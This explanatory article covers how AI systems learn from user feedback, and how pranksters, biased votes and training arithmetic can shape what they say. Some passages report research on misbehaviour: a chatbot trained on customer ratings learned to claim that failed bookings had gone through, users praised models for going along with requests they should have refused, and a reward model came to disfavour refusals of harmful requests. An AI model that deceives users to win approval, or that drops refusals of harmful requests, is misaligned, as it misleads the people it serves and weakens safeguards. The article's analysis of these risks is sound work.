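# Training language-learning AI on user feedback, and the risk that users teach it offensive or nonsensical language

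## A machine that learns language from the people who talk to it

Training on user feedback means changing an AI system in response to how ordinary users react to what it says. They might give a thumbs-up, complain, correct it, or ask the same question again in different words. So far, most of the feedback used to train chatbots has come from annotators paid to rate replies. People say silly and nasty things to machines, sometimes on purpose, and a machine that learns from its users may come to talk the same way.

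Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher at the company Novamente, described a virtual parrot that would learn language from the people who talked to it. The parrot appears in an essay for general readers, *AI Meets the Metaverse*, and in a 2007 journal article, *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*. The article is a reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI to come from scanning and emulating brains. Goertzel thought it might come sooner from learning programs that, like the parrot, have bodies in virtual worlds such as Second Life, where people move about as animated figures.

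In this imagined scenario, millions of talking parrots are spread across these worlds, each with its own memories, habits and human friends. They all share a single knowledge of English, which a learning algorithm keeps improving from their conversations. When one parrot works out a new word from its owner, all the others in effect learn it too. Proulx (2007), in a summary of the article, lists the other ingredients: a built-in motivation to use language correctly, thousands of human teachers, and an appeal to the "wisdom of crowds".

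Goertzel judges the flock's English by how people respond to it rather than by a textbook. A parrot has spoken well if its human friends reward it and it gets what it asked for. If a parrot asks for a ball and its owner brings one, that is evidence that the parrot has the word right. If the owner brings a hat or just stares, something went wrong. Goertzel expected this standard to hold up even against pranksters who misteach the parrot for fun.

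Goertzel's group did build a talking animal, but did not use it to test the parrot's main premise, that an AI could learn English from reward. In March 2008, The Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* reported that Novamente had demonstrated an AI-controlled pet for worlds like Second Life. *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, by Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, describes the software, PetBrain, which ran a virtual dog. The dog could pick out the red ball when told to grab it, and could say what was next to the tree. But much of the translation from English into logic and back relied on hand-written rules. When the rules didn't cover an answer, the dog said, "I know the answer, but I don't know how to say it". The dog could learn from reward, but the team had used that ability for behaviour other than language. They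 called some of the hand-written rules a stopgap, to be replaced by rules learned from experience.

### How a reaction becomes a lesson

The parrot's modern counterpart is a language model, a program that computes how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. It replies to a user by choosing one token after another.

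Before a model can learn from a user's reaction, the developer usually has to turn that reaction into a reward, a numerical score for the model's reply. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a current way of doing this for AI assistants that run on people's own devices. A separate judging model looks at each reply and what came next, such as the user's answer or an error message. It votes +1, −1 or 0 several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward. Training then adjusts the assistant's weights to make replies like the well-rewarded ones more probable.

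Much of what looks like learning in a conversation doesn't change the model's weights. If a user asks for a shorter answer and gets one, the model has only used the request as part of its input, and the next user will get the long answer again. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its classification on this difference, separating feedback that improves a single episode from feedback that permanently changes the model. A model could learn English from its users only through the permanent kind.

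Reinforcement, or training by reward, is easy to confuse with imitation, which means learning to produce what users say. A virtual parrot listed on the Second Life Marketplace learns purely by imitation. It picks up words spoken within 20 metres and repeats them, and its owner can adjust how fast it learns or force a particular word on it. This parrot learns a swear word from hearing it, whether or not anyone enjoys hearing it back. Goertzel's parrot may hear the same word, but to learn it, the parrot also has to try the word out and find that people reward it.

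Real systems mix the methods. *A pragmatic path toward endowing virtually-embodied AIs with human-level linguistic capability* (Goertzel, 2008) reports teaching virtual agents simple tricks and communicative acts by "imitation-reinforcement-correction". A treat or a frown is evaluative feedback, which rates the reply, while a correction is directive feedback, which tells the system what the reply should have been. In Wang and Chen's example, a user tells an assistant "you should have checked the file first". The judging model can turn that sentence into a hint and compare the assistant's word choices with and without it. The feedback then applies to individual words, whereas a reward of −1 only marks the whole reply as bad. Directive feedback is scarcer than evaluative feedback, because every scored reply yields an evaluation but a user response like "thanks, looks good" contains no instructions.

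Online shops already have logs full of directive feedback. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that learns from real shopping conversations. A language model reads the customer's next message and sorts it by type, such as a complaint that a recommendation ignored a stated requirement, or a comparison of two products that reveals a preference. If the customer sends no further message, the system checks whether they eventually bought something.

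A purchase is implicit feedback because the developer has to infer the customer's satisfaction from it. A thumbs-up is explicit because the user intends it as feedback. Researchers differ slightly in how they apply these terms. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) treat users' reactions in ordinary conversation logs as implicit feedback. They studied logs because stopping people to ask for direct feedback can be disruptive. Wang and colleagues count typing "that worked" as explicit feedback and simply asking again as implicit.

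### Lessons for everyone and lessons for one

Goertzel's flock depends on sorting what each parrot learns. The name of its owner's cat should stay in that parrot's own memory, while the meaning of "ball" should go into the English that all the parrots use. Anyone who trains a chatbot faces the same choice between shared lessons, which change the system for everyone, and local lessons, which are kept for the user who taught them.

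People rarely say whether their feedback applies only to them or to everyone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. This is a clear and sincere instruction, but it doesn't mean that all pasta recipes should be vegan. The researchers collected complaints and corrections from real conversations and had a language model decide which ones held a usable lesson for answering the same question from any future user. It accepted 47.9 percent. A human annotator who checked 165 of its verdicts agreed with 86.1 percent of them. So even without pranksters, roughly half of users' objections are unsuitable as lessons for answering everyone.

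The same training method can improve a model for users in general or adapt it to one person. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability a model assigns to each word of its own reply before and after it is given the user's next message, then train it towards the second set of probabilities. Training on 14,000 logged conversations from many people made a mid-sized model somewhat better at following instructions in general. The method also adapted the model to individual simulated users with different preferences. Whether what the model learns affects many people or only one depends on whose messages are used in the update and who talks to the model afterwards.

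### What the chatbot knows before it meets anyone

The parrot has to learn most or all of its English from its users, but a present-day chatbot already knows English when its first user arrives. It learned the language in a stage called pre-training, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. This taught it to imitate people who were mostly not talking to a machine. Developers then usually train the model further on the judgements of paid annotators. User feedback adds to this earlier training.

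Users therefore seem to have different things left to teach. Kleine Buening and colleagues give the example of a model told to answer yes or no when asked whether water is wet. It replies that yes, water is wet, and the user objects that they wanted only the one word. The model could already have given the right reply, and the complaint makes that reply more likely next time without teaching the model what "yes" means or how to build a sentence.

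A prankster who wants to ruin a chatbot's grammar has to undo an enormous amount of pre-training, unlike a prankster teaching a parrot. But the pre-training text also contains plenty of insults and nonsense, so the chatbot can already produce a fluent insult, and a user who wants more insults only has to encourage them.

Developers want users' reactions even when the model already speaks English. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give three reasons in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*: the data costs nothing to collect, satisfied users are good for business, and feedback from a particular person can be used to fit the system to that person. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, add that annotators judge replies in artificial settings, and that the supply of their judgements grows only as fast as the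 labelling budget, while user feedback grows with use.

Users give chatbots a lot of feedback. Jin and colleagues had a model classify the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5 percent of those messages, the user was trying again and giving some feedback in the process. Only 1.25 percent contained open praise, so a model that learned only from praise would learn little from them. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, developers have mostly discarded this kind of data because they lacked a good method of learning from it.

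There is also evidence that users notice things a model would miss by itself. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked models to improve faulty replies from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's complaint. A small model addressed the complaint in 26 percent of cases without seeing it and 53 percent when shown it. A larger model did so in 70 and 89 percent. These figures are approximate because a language model did the grading, and it agreed only modestly with human checks on the real conversations. They also measure the repair of a single reply, and a training update is harder to get right. Liu and colleagues tried to extract training lessons from what users said, and saw gains on short test questions but none on longer, more complex ones.

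### Offensive, nonsensical, or false

"Bad language" can mean several things, and a teacher can cause one without causing the others. A useful starting point is linguistic competence, which is knowledge of a language's grammar and meanings and, in a wider sense, of when an expression is appropriate.

Offensive language fails only on that last part. Suppose a parrot greets strangers with an obscenity because its owner laughed the first time and gave it a treat. The bird may have the grammar and meaning right, and by Goertzel's standard it has done well, since a human friend rewarded it. Whether the bird is corrected depends on how the next listener reacts.

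Nonsensical language is a failure of grammar or meaning. The parrot says "tree" for "ball", or strings words together in a way nobody can follow. The other half of Goertzel's standard is useful here, because a parrot that asks for the tree when it wants the ball is unlikely to get the ball, even from someone who finds the mistake funny.

A false statement can be perfectly fluent. Don-Yehiya and colleagues created examples by making small changes to good replies. They changed a sentence saying that high inflation forced a central bank to raise interest rates so that it said the rate rise forced the inflation. They also cut the last few words from a database command to delete inactive users, which made it a command to delete all users. Errors like these are hard for an outside observer to spot. The researchers gave a strong judging model pairs of revised replies in which only one had fixed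 the planted error. They used only errors that the larger model had needed feedback to fix. The judge preferred the corrected reply 54.6 percent of the time.

Users may reward a mistake they don't notice. Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on feedback from simulated customers who wanted to book tickets. The booking tool returned an error that the customers could not see. They tended to rate the chatbot lower when it reported the error, and over repeated rounds of training it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it discouraged the trip instead, by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

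## What a user's reaction says about a reply

A user's reaction to a reply can depend on at least four things: whether the user understood it, whether it was true, whether it was appropriate, and whether the user enjoyed it. A single reward can't distinguish between them. For example, a customer might give a thumbs-up when a chatbot confirms a booking that never went through. The customer understood the reply and liked it, but didn't know it was false.

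Some reactions are good evidence of one of the four and poor evidence of the rest. Suppose a parrot says "throw me to the ball", and the owner laughs and gives it a treat. The owner enjoyed the sentence, but the treat also rewards the bad grammar. Whether the owner throws the ball is more useful evidence, because an owner who throws it has understood the parrot despite the grammar, while one who only laughs may not have understood.

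A thumbs-down on an unwelcome answer is harder to interpret. Suppose a user asks whether their novel is ready to send to publishers, and the chatbot says it isn't. The thumbs-down might mean that the verdict is wrong, that the wording was rude, or that the user is disappointed. A written complaint could show that the problem was rudeness, but not whether the novel is ready, since the user asked because they weren't sure.

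Users are the best judges of whether they understood or enjoyed a reply, but not of whether it was true. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) point out in *Reading Between the Lines*, their study of a coding assistant at Google, that a correct answer may frustrate a developer who doesn't understand it. Users have only partial authority on whether a reply was appropriate. Someone who asks for a cruel joke about a colleague may find it suitable even if the colleague would object.

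### Votes, words and silence

Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States in August 2022. Users could like or dislike each reply, and choose a reason for a dislike from a menu. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) compares these reactions with paid annotators' judgments of thousands of the same replies. The annotators called 89.7 percent of the liked replies good, but they also approved of 82.5 percent of the replies that got no vote, so a like added little information. Dislikes were more informative. The annotators approved of only 38.4 percent of the replies that users had marked as off topic, but 53.2 percent of those marked as nonsensical. Either the users or the annotators could be wrong about the replies marked as nonsensical, since the annotators may have read more patiently, but only the user knew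 what they had meant to ask.

A menu of reasons for disliking a reply helps only if it separates the possible complaints. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), an earlier report on the same chatbot, lists "Nonsensical / Incorrect" as a single reason, so a user who chose it might have meant that the reply was gibberish or that it was clear but false.

Written praise and complaints can be more specific than votes, but someone has to find them among ordinary messages. Nam and colleagues had a language model rate the tone of what developers typed to the Google assistant. At first it often mistook pasted error messages for negative comments, so the researchers had it ignore the pasted text. Its ratings then matched those of human readers about 75 percent of the time. Even a correctly rated "thank you" may be only politeness, and people sometimes thank an assistant for work that failed.

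A correction is the most specific reaction because it identifies what the user wanted changed, but the reply may still have been a good answer to the original request. Liu and colleagues took replies that users had complained about and had a stronger model rewrite them, once using only the original request and once using the complaint as well. The conversations came from LMSYS, a collection from a website where people compare chatbots. An automatic scorer given only the original request rated the version that used the complaint higher 19 percent of the time. When the scorer was also given the complaint, this rose to 48 percent. Many corrections probably add a preference the user hadn't mentioned before, as with the vegan who asked for a pasta recipe.

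A repeated request often means that the system misunderstood, but someone who asks for a joke twice may simply want another joke. Repetition can also distort measures such as conversation length. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports that some of the longest conversations in its voice chatbot data were long because users kept repeating themselves, and that some of the shortest began when a user set off the chatbot by accident.

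Silence is ambiguous because people leave when they have what they need or when they give up. It can still be useful when the user has a clear alternative to staying silent. *Bsmooth* (2016) describes a search system that offers a default meaning for an ambiguous term, and the user can accept it or choose another. In the experiments, people leaned towards accepting the default, whatever it was, by only about 5 percent. A chatbot's user usually sees one long reply with no alternative beside it, so accepting it without comment means much less.

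Long conversations can be a good sign or a bad one. *Data-Efficient Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2020) analysed conversations from the 2017 Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for chatbots that talk with the public. Longer conversations contained more praise, which is partly to be expected, since they have more room for it. Users' ratings did not correlate with what they had said during the conversations. At Google, by contrast, conversations with a negative tone were the longest, at about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. People chatting for fun stay because they are enjoying it, but a programmer may stay because the program still doesn't work.

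### Cobot's five months in LambdaMOO

In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues describe a program of the same name that learned from the reactions of a whole community. It ran in LambdaMOO, a text-only virtual world where users walked between rooms, talked, and typed gestures such as hugs. Users trained it from May to October 2000. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, including bringing up a topic, commenting on the mood of the room, introducing two people, staying quiet, and starting a "roll call", a local word game in which one user announces a sentiment and others sign up to it.

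Users could type "reward" or "punish" at any time. Cobot also treated a hug as a weaker reward and a spanking as a weaker punishment. It kept a separate record of each user's preferences and chose its actions by combining the preferences of whoever was in the room. The researchers did this partly to stop the most eager trainers from dominating everyone else.

Over the five months, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users. Of these users, 218 gave 20 or fewer, and most showed no clear preference for any action. One, whom the researchers call User M, gave 594, nearly a fifth of the total. User M loved roll calls, and Cobot learned to choose them 99 percent of the time for that user. User S preferred comments on the room. User O disliked roll calls when there had already been several. User P followed Cobot to its private room, trained it there,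 and seemed to want it to behave differently when they were alone.

These users were rewarding Cobot for what they enjoyed, and their tastes differed. Isbell, Kearns and colleagues (2006) explain in a longer account, *Cobot in LambdaMOO*, that a "zap" of static electricity was a friendly greeting from some users and a sign of extreme displeasure from others. Cobot also credited each reward to the last action it had chosen, though the user might have been reacting to its answer to a question.

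The average reward fell over the five months, even though Cobot was getting better at doing what its keenest trainers wanted. The researchers think satisfied users saw no need to keep rewarding it and others got bored. Users M and S both gave less feedback as Cobot learned their tastes, which fits the first explanation, but boredom could have had the same effect. A developer who judged Cobot by its average reward would have concluded that it was getting worse.

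Cobot learned from user feedback which sort of remark to make, but its wording came from templates, newspapers and other users. In conversation, it often replied with sentences from documents such as the Unabomber's manifesto, which it picked by matching words. Many made no sense in context, but users seemed to ignore those and remember the ones that sounded intelligent. Users had less patience with LambdaMOO's Cockatoo, a virtual bird that repeated things it had overheard, and most of what they did to it was gag it.

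### Finding rewards in conversation logs

Most chatbot conversations contain no votes, so researchers have tried to find feedback in what users type next. Liu and colleagues first read 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, and labelled every user message after the first. They looked for praise and for four signs of dissatisfaction: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and explaining how to fix it, and asking for something the reply had left out. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half of the conversations. Their agreement on whether a message was positive, negative or neither was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

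People seem to agree much less about how well a whole conversation went. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that annotators' agreement on the quality of ChatGPT conversations was only 0.13 on the same scale.

In Liu and colleagues' sample, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and praise was rare. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found far less feedback in WildChat. A language model classified 82 percent of 10,000 follow-up messages as neutral, 17 percent as negative and 1 percent as positive. The results differ partly because Peng and colleagues counted only explicit approval or disapproval, whereas Liu and colleagues also counted requests for missing information.

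Praise is rare, and it can come from users with bad intentions. Liu and colleagues used an automatic scorer to rate the toxicity of user messages from the two collections. From each collection, they took 1,000 messages that had led to praised replies, 1,000 that had led to criticised replies and 1,000 at random. The messages behind the praised replies were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the model for going along with requests it should have refused, and encouraging it to go further. However, the researchers relied on a language model to identify praise, and in the conversations they had labelled by hand, only about a quarter of the messages it marked as praise were correct. Such errors are more likely to hide a difference in toxicity than to create one, but they make its size uncertain.

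Training on this feedback gave mixed results. The simplest method, which made praised replies more probable and criticised ones less so, barely changed the performance of one small model, Vicuna, on a test of short questions and worsened it on a test of long, complex ones. In a second method, directive feedback, a stronger model rewrote the criticised replies to address the complaints, and the small models learned to imitate the rewrites. With complaints from WildChat, Vicuna scored 6.86 out of 10 on the short questions, compared with 6.38 when the stronger model rewrote replies without seeing the complaints. On the complex questions, seeing the complaints lowered the score from 28.0 to 23.4. The best results on the complex questions came from rewriting randomly chosen replies without using any feedback. Liu and colleagues suggest that users already state what they want in these questions,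 so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow the stated ones less closely.

Peng and colleagues had more success by training a reward model, which is a separate model that predicts how users would react to a reply. Such a model can score replies that no user has ever seen. They sorted users' reactions into rejection, correction, neutral, engagement and satisfaction, and threw out most of the neutral ones. This left about 186,000 examples, scored from 1 for rejection to 4 for satisfaction. For any new reply, the reward model estimates the probability that the user's reaction would rank above each of the lower levels, and adds these up:

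reward = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the reward is 2.5, the average level of reaction that the model expects.

On a hard test of choosing a correct answer over a wrong one with a more attractive style, the larger of Peng and colleagues' two reward models chose correctly 69.7 percent of the time. The best of eight conventional reward models did so 62.8 percent of the time. Peng and colleagues think their model did better because real users complain about long-winded wrong answers. Another possible reason is that their instructions let the labelling model judge the reply's quality when a user's message was unclear, and record a good reply as engagement and a poor one as rejection. Some of the knowledge that seems to come from users may therefore come from the labelling model.

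The same study shows that misreading a few complaints can do a lot of damage. Users often object when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, though the refusal may be clear and true. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 of these complaints, about 0.3 percent of their examples. Without the corrections, the smaller reward model learned to disfavor refusals whatever the request. Its accuracy at preferring a refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4 to 28.5 percent, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a needless refusal rose from 72.0 to 97.0 percent.

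### Who reacts at all

Users vote on few replies. At Google, developers voted on 0.6 percent of turns and in 2 percent of conversations. BlenderBot 3's users voted more often. They liked or disliked a little over 4 percent of its replies, and 31 percent of them voted at least once. Nam and colleagues attribute the low rate at Google to people's reluctance to interrupt their work. They could find a positive or negative reaction in about 8 percent of turns by reading the tone of messages.

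The scarcity of votes would matter less if the voters were a random sample, but people mostly vote when they are delighted or annoyed. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 replies, of which 8,300 are good. If 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users vote, the developer sees 83 likes and 170 dislikes, and may conclude that only a third of the replies were good.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system with a satisfaction rate of 34 percent based on votes alone, and an estimated 83 percent after correcting for who votes. BlenderBot 3 received roughly as many likes as dislikes, but the paid annotators judged 83.1 percent of its replies to be good.

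A developer can't tell from votes alone how large the bias is. A low share of likes could come from a bad system, or from a good one whose satisfied users don't vote. Morandi and Viswanathan tested a correction on simulated votes. With rough estimates of how often users vote and how much more likely unhappy users are to do so, the correction came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality. Similar methods without that information were off by 22 to 33 points. The researchers suggest estimating these voting rates from the votes themselves, but the balance of likes and dislikes also depends on how good the replies were. A developer would probably need to have a random sample of replies rated as well.

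The bias can affect what a model learns as well as how good it looks. If nine users in ten are happy with short answers but say nothing, and the tenth always complains, training on the complaints will make the answers longer for all ten. Feedback from more people helps to some extent. Peng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size and got better reward models when the examples came from ten times as many users. But collecting feedback from more users still leaves out those who never react.

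Hostile users may rate replies less often than other users do. Xu and colleagues classed a conversation with BlenderBot 3 as adversarial if an automatic filter flagged more than 5 percent of its messages as unsafe. Users in these conversations liked 1.5 percent of the replies, compared with 2.6 percent elsewhere, and also disliked a smaller share. Yet these users wrote 29 percent of all the messages people sent to BlenderBot 3, and a model trained to imitate its users would have learned from all of them.

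## How a reward changes what the system says

Training on rewards repeats three steps. The model draws a reply at random according to its current probabilities, someone's reaction determines the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make that reply more or less probable.

Researchers call the usual method policy gradient, a policy being the rule by which a system chooses what to do. It is easiest to follow for a system that chooses among a few fixed replies. Each reply has a score. To turn the scores into probabilities, the system raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so a higher score means a more probable reply. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the rule for this case:

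change in a reply's score = step size × p × (its reward − the average reward)

Here p is the reply's current probability, and the average reward weights each reply by how often the system gives it. The rule describes the expected change, but an update based on a single reply is much noisier.

Suppose a parrot wants its ball. It asks clearly with probability 0.6, garbles the request with probability 0.3 and shouts an obscenity with probability 0.1. Its listeners are all helpers, meaning people who give sincere feedback. They reward the clear request with +1 and the other two replies with −1. The average reward is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, and one step of size 1 has these effects:

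| Reply | Probability before | Reward | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.6 | +1 | +0.48 | 0.76 |
| Garbled | 0.3 | −1 | −0.36 | 0.17 |
| Obscene | 0.1 | −1 | −0.12 | 0.07 |

A second step brings the probabilities to about 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05. If some listeners were pranksters, the rewards in the table would be different, but the same arithmetic would apply.

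The helpers disliked the obscenity as much as the garbled request, but in the first step the obscenity's probability fell by only 30 percent, while the garbled request's fell by 45 percent. The system rarely swears, and this rule reduces rare bad language slowly because the helpers have few chances to object to it.

The rule compares each reward with the average, so a reply can earn a positive reward and still become less common. If kind listeners gave +1 for the clear request and +0.5 for everything else, the average would be 0.8. The garbled and obscene replies would still become less common, but at a quarter of the speed.

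Punishing one reply also shifts probability to others. When the parrot swears and gets −1, the program lowers the obscenity's score and raises the score of every other reply in proportion to how probable that reply already is. Punishment therefore works well if the parrot mostly speaks clearly, but mainly produces more gibberish if the parrot mostly talks gibberish.

A real language model has too many possible replies to list, so it calculates the probability of a reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A single reward for the reply therefore raises or lowers the probabilities of all its tokens together. If a user gives a thumbs-up to a long answer with one clumsy sentence, that sentence becomes more probable along with the rest. All replies also depend on the same weights, so an update based on one reply changes the probabilities of others that nobody has rated.

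### The anchor

Without any restraint, the parrot would learn to ask clearly almost every time. That would be fine for the parrot, but a chatbot's rewards are only a rough measure of what people want, so maximizing them can produce bad replies. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for restraining the model. A reward model is accurate only for replies similar to those it has learned from, and an unrestrained chatbot may settle on one high-scoring answer instead of giving varied ones.

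Developers therefore often add an anchor, a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the model it started as. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new, old)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies that the new model gives. The number β sets the strength of the anchor. This problem has an exact solution:

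new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the results to add up to 1. With a strong anchor, β = 5, the parrot's three probabilities are 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08, close to their starting values. With β = 1 they are 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02, and with β = 0.5 the parrot asks clearly 99 percent of the time.

The garbled request stays three times as common as the obscenity at every value of β, because the two earn the same reward. In general, when users have no preference between two replies, an anchored model keeps producing them in the same ratio as before. For this reason, user feedback probably leaves much of how a chatbot talks unchanged.

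### Learning directly from pairs and votes

The anchor formula can also be turned around. If training on a reward changes a reply's probability by a known amount, the change in probability shows what the reward must have been:

implied reward = β × log(new probability / old probability)

The formula also includes a constant, which is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Developers can use this formula to train a model on people's judgements without first building a reward model.

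Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues, trains a model on pairs of replies. Someone sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Training then raises σ(implied reward of the chosen reply − implied reward of the rejected one), where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Both implied rewards contain the same constant, which cancels out in the subtraction. The update makes the chosen reply more probable and the rejected one less so, with the most weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model could degenerate.

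Most users see only one reply at a time, so they vote on single replies instead of choosing between two. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to train on these votes. The method is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO compares a reply's implied reward with a reference point z, whereas DPO compares it with the implied reward of a second reply. Training raises σ(implied reward − z) for a liked reply and σ(z − implied reward) for a disliked one.

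The reference point, z, measures how far the model has drifted overall from its earlier version. A crude change that makes liked replies more probable by shifting everything else too will also raise z, so the model makes no progress. To improve, it has to learn what distinguishes the liked replies.

KTO works well even when likes and dislikes are unbalanced, as happens when unhappy users vote more than happy ones. If there are ten dislikes for every like, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each like 10 to 15 times the weight of a dislike. They discarded 90 percent of the liked replies in one dataset, reweighted the rest, and still got a better model than DPO produced from the full set of pairs. But reweighting can't recover the opinions of satisfied users who never voted. Most of the votes in these experiments came from splitting existing pairs into a like and a dislike, so they were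 cleaner than the votes a deployed chatbot collects.

A useful side effect of the method is that mistaken votes tend to have little influence on training. If a reply's probability has already fallen far below its starting value, a stray like for that reply has almost no effect. Correct votes that contradict most of what the model has learned also tend to have little influence, so the model may not learn what only a few users can teach it.

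KTO and DPO can also differ when users disagree. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer reply A to reply B, but the model started out four times as likely to give B. With a strong anchor, β = 1, the best model under DPO still gives B more than twice as often as A. KTO's update moves the model towards A if likes and dislikes have equal weight. With a weaker anchor, β = 0.1, the best model under DPO also favours A, by about 14 to 1.

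### Replies the model almost never gives

The anchor formula multiplies a reply's old probability, so a reply that starts at exactly zero stays there. But a language model gives hardly any reply a probability of exactly zero. With β = 0.1, the probability of a reply that earns +1 grows by a factor of about 485 million relative to that of a reply that earns −1, so a reply that began as one in a million could become the usual one.

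The formula describes the end of training, when the reward of every reply has had its full effect. The model has to give a reply at least once before that reply can earn a reward.

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing one exact sentence, a film quotation comparing life to a box of chocolates. A model that began with about a 3.5 percent probability of producing the sentence made no progress for 40 training steps and then learned it. A smaller model that began at about 0.5 percent never learned it.

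*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on 9 million text games in which the player has to get past obstacles such as a locked chest. A key normally opens the chest four times in five. Occasionally the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. For the most reliable locks, the best policy is to try the key twice and then switch to another tool. The researchers controlled how often the games showed this switch, then trained the models further with a reward for winning. This further training compared several attempts at each problem, so a group of attempts could teach the switch only if at least one of them switched and won.

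Nine of the ten training runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in 1 of 23 relevant decisions in the games, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer. Reward made these models worse. They kept earning rewards with the key, and their probability of using the hammer fell by a quarter to a half.

More practice can overcome this. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict whether a run would learn to switch from the number of groups likely to contain a winning switch. With about 10 such groups, one run in ten learned to switch. With 35, half did, and with 80, nine in ten did. When the researchers gave the 1-in-232 models four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs succeeded. The model that failed to learn the film quotation might also have learned it with more attempts. Millions of users may therefore be able to teach a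 chatbot something that a small test group could not.

Rewards can also make a reply more likely when the model has never tried that exact reply. In one run, the model never used the hammer on a particular obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching to the hammer there rose by 93 percentage points. Training on the other obstacles had taught it the general skill of trying the other tool. Similarly, a parrot rewarded for asking politely for balls and hats might start asking politely for biscuits.

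Partial credit is another way around the problem. When Clay and colleagues gave higher rewards to outputs that needed fewer edits to match the target, models could learn outputs that they almost never produced at the start. A parent gives partial credit by cheering when a baby says "ba" for "ball". Chatbot users rarely do, because a thumbs-up is all or nothing, but a user who praises each improved draft comes close.

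Even when a model occasionally gives the best reply, a fairly good reply that it gives more often can displace it. For example, a parrot might talk gibberish 94 percent of the time, ask clumsily 5 percent of the time and ask clearly 1 percent of the time, with rewards of 0.1, 0.9 and 1 respectively. A first training step of size 1 raises the score of the clumsy request by 0.038 but the score of the clear one by only 0.009, because the parrot asks clumsily more often. Mei and colleagues, who use these numbers as an example of a bad start, proved that the exact rule eventually reaches the best reply. However, their guarantee of how quickly it does so becomes weaker the lower the best reply's probability falls along the way.

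Mei and Osband (2026) show in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that a system can take exponentially long to leave a bad habit, and that the best reply may at first become even rarer. They propose weighting each update by how surprising the reply was as well as by its reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, any training method that uses only rewards for finished answers can need exponentially many rewards to improve much on the starting model.

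Training by imitation avoids all this, because a training program can raise the probability of any text it is given, including a sentence the model would never have produced by itself.

### Turning corrections into training

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards, written corrections and worked examples by how much information they carry. A reward may contain a single bit, good or bad. A worked example contains the entire answer but takes a lot of work to write. A written correction falls between the two. It can point to the mistake or suggest a fix, and people write such corrections all the time.

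One way to use a comment is to have the model answer again after seeing it, and reward the second answer. Song and colleagues found that this improved the second answers but hardly improved the first ones. The models had learned to use comments, but users want a good answer without having to comment first. So the researchers trained the models to give their corrected second answers on the first try, without seeing the comments.

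Song and colleagues also had to choose which average reward to compare the second answers with. If the comments are good, nearly all the second answers earn the full reward, so comparing them with their own average makes the update close to zero. Song and colleagues used the average reward of the first answers instead, so the model kept learning until its first answers were good too. The comments came from automated judges, and the tasks were puzzles, mathematics and creative writing.

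A correction can introduce something new, because the second answer may contain wording that the model would hardly ever have used on its first try. *OpenClaw-RL* is more conservative. It trains an assistant towards the words it would choose after seeing a hint drawn from the user's correction, but at each point in the reply it adjusts only a few tokens, normally the four that were already most probable. The correction therefore mostly reorders choices that the model was already likely to make.

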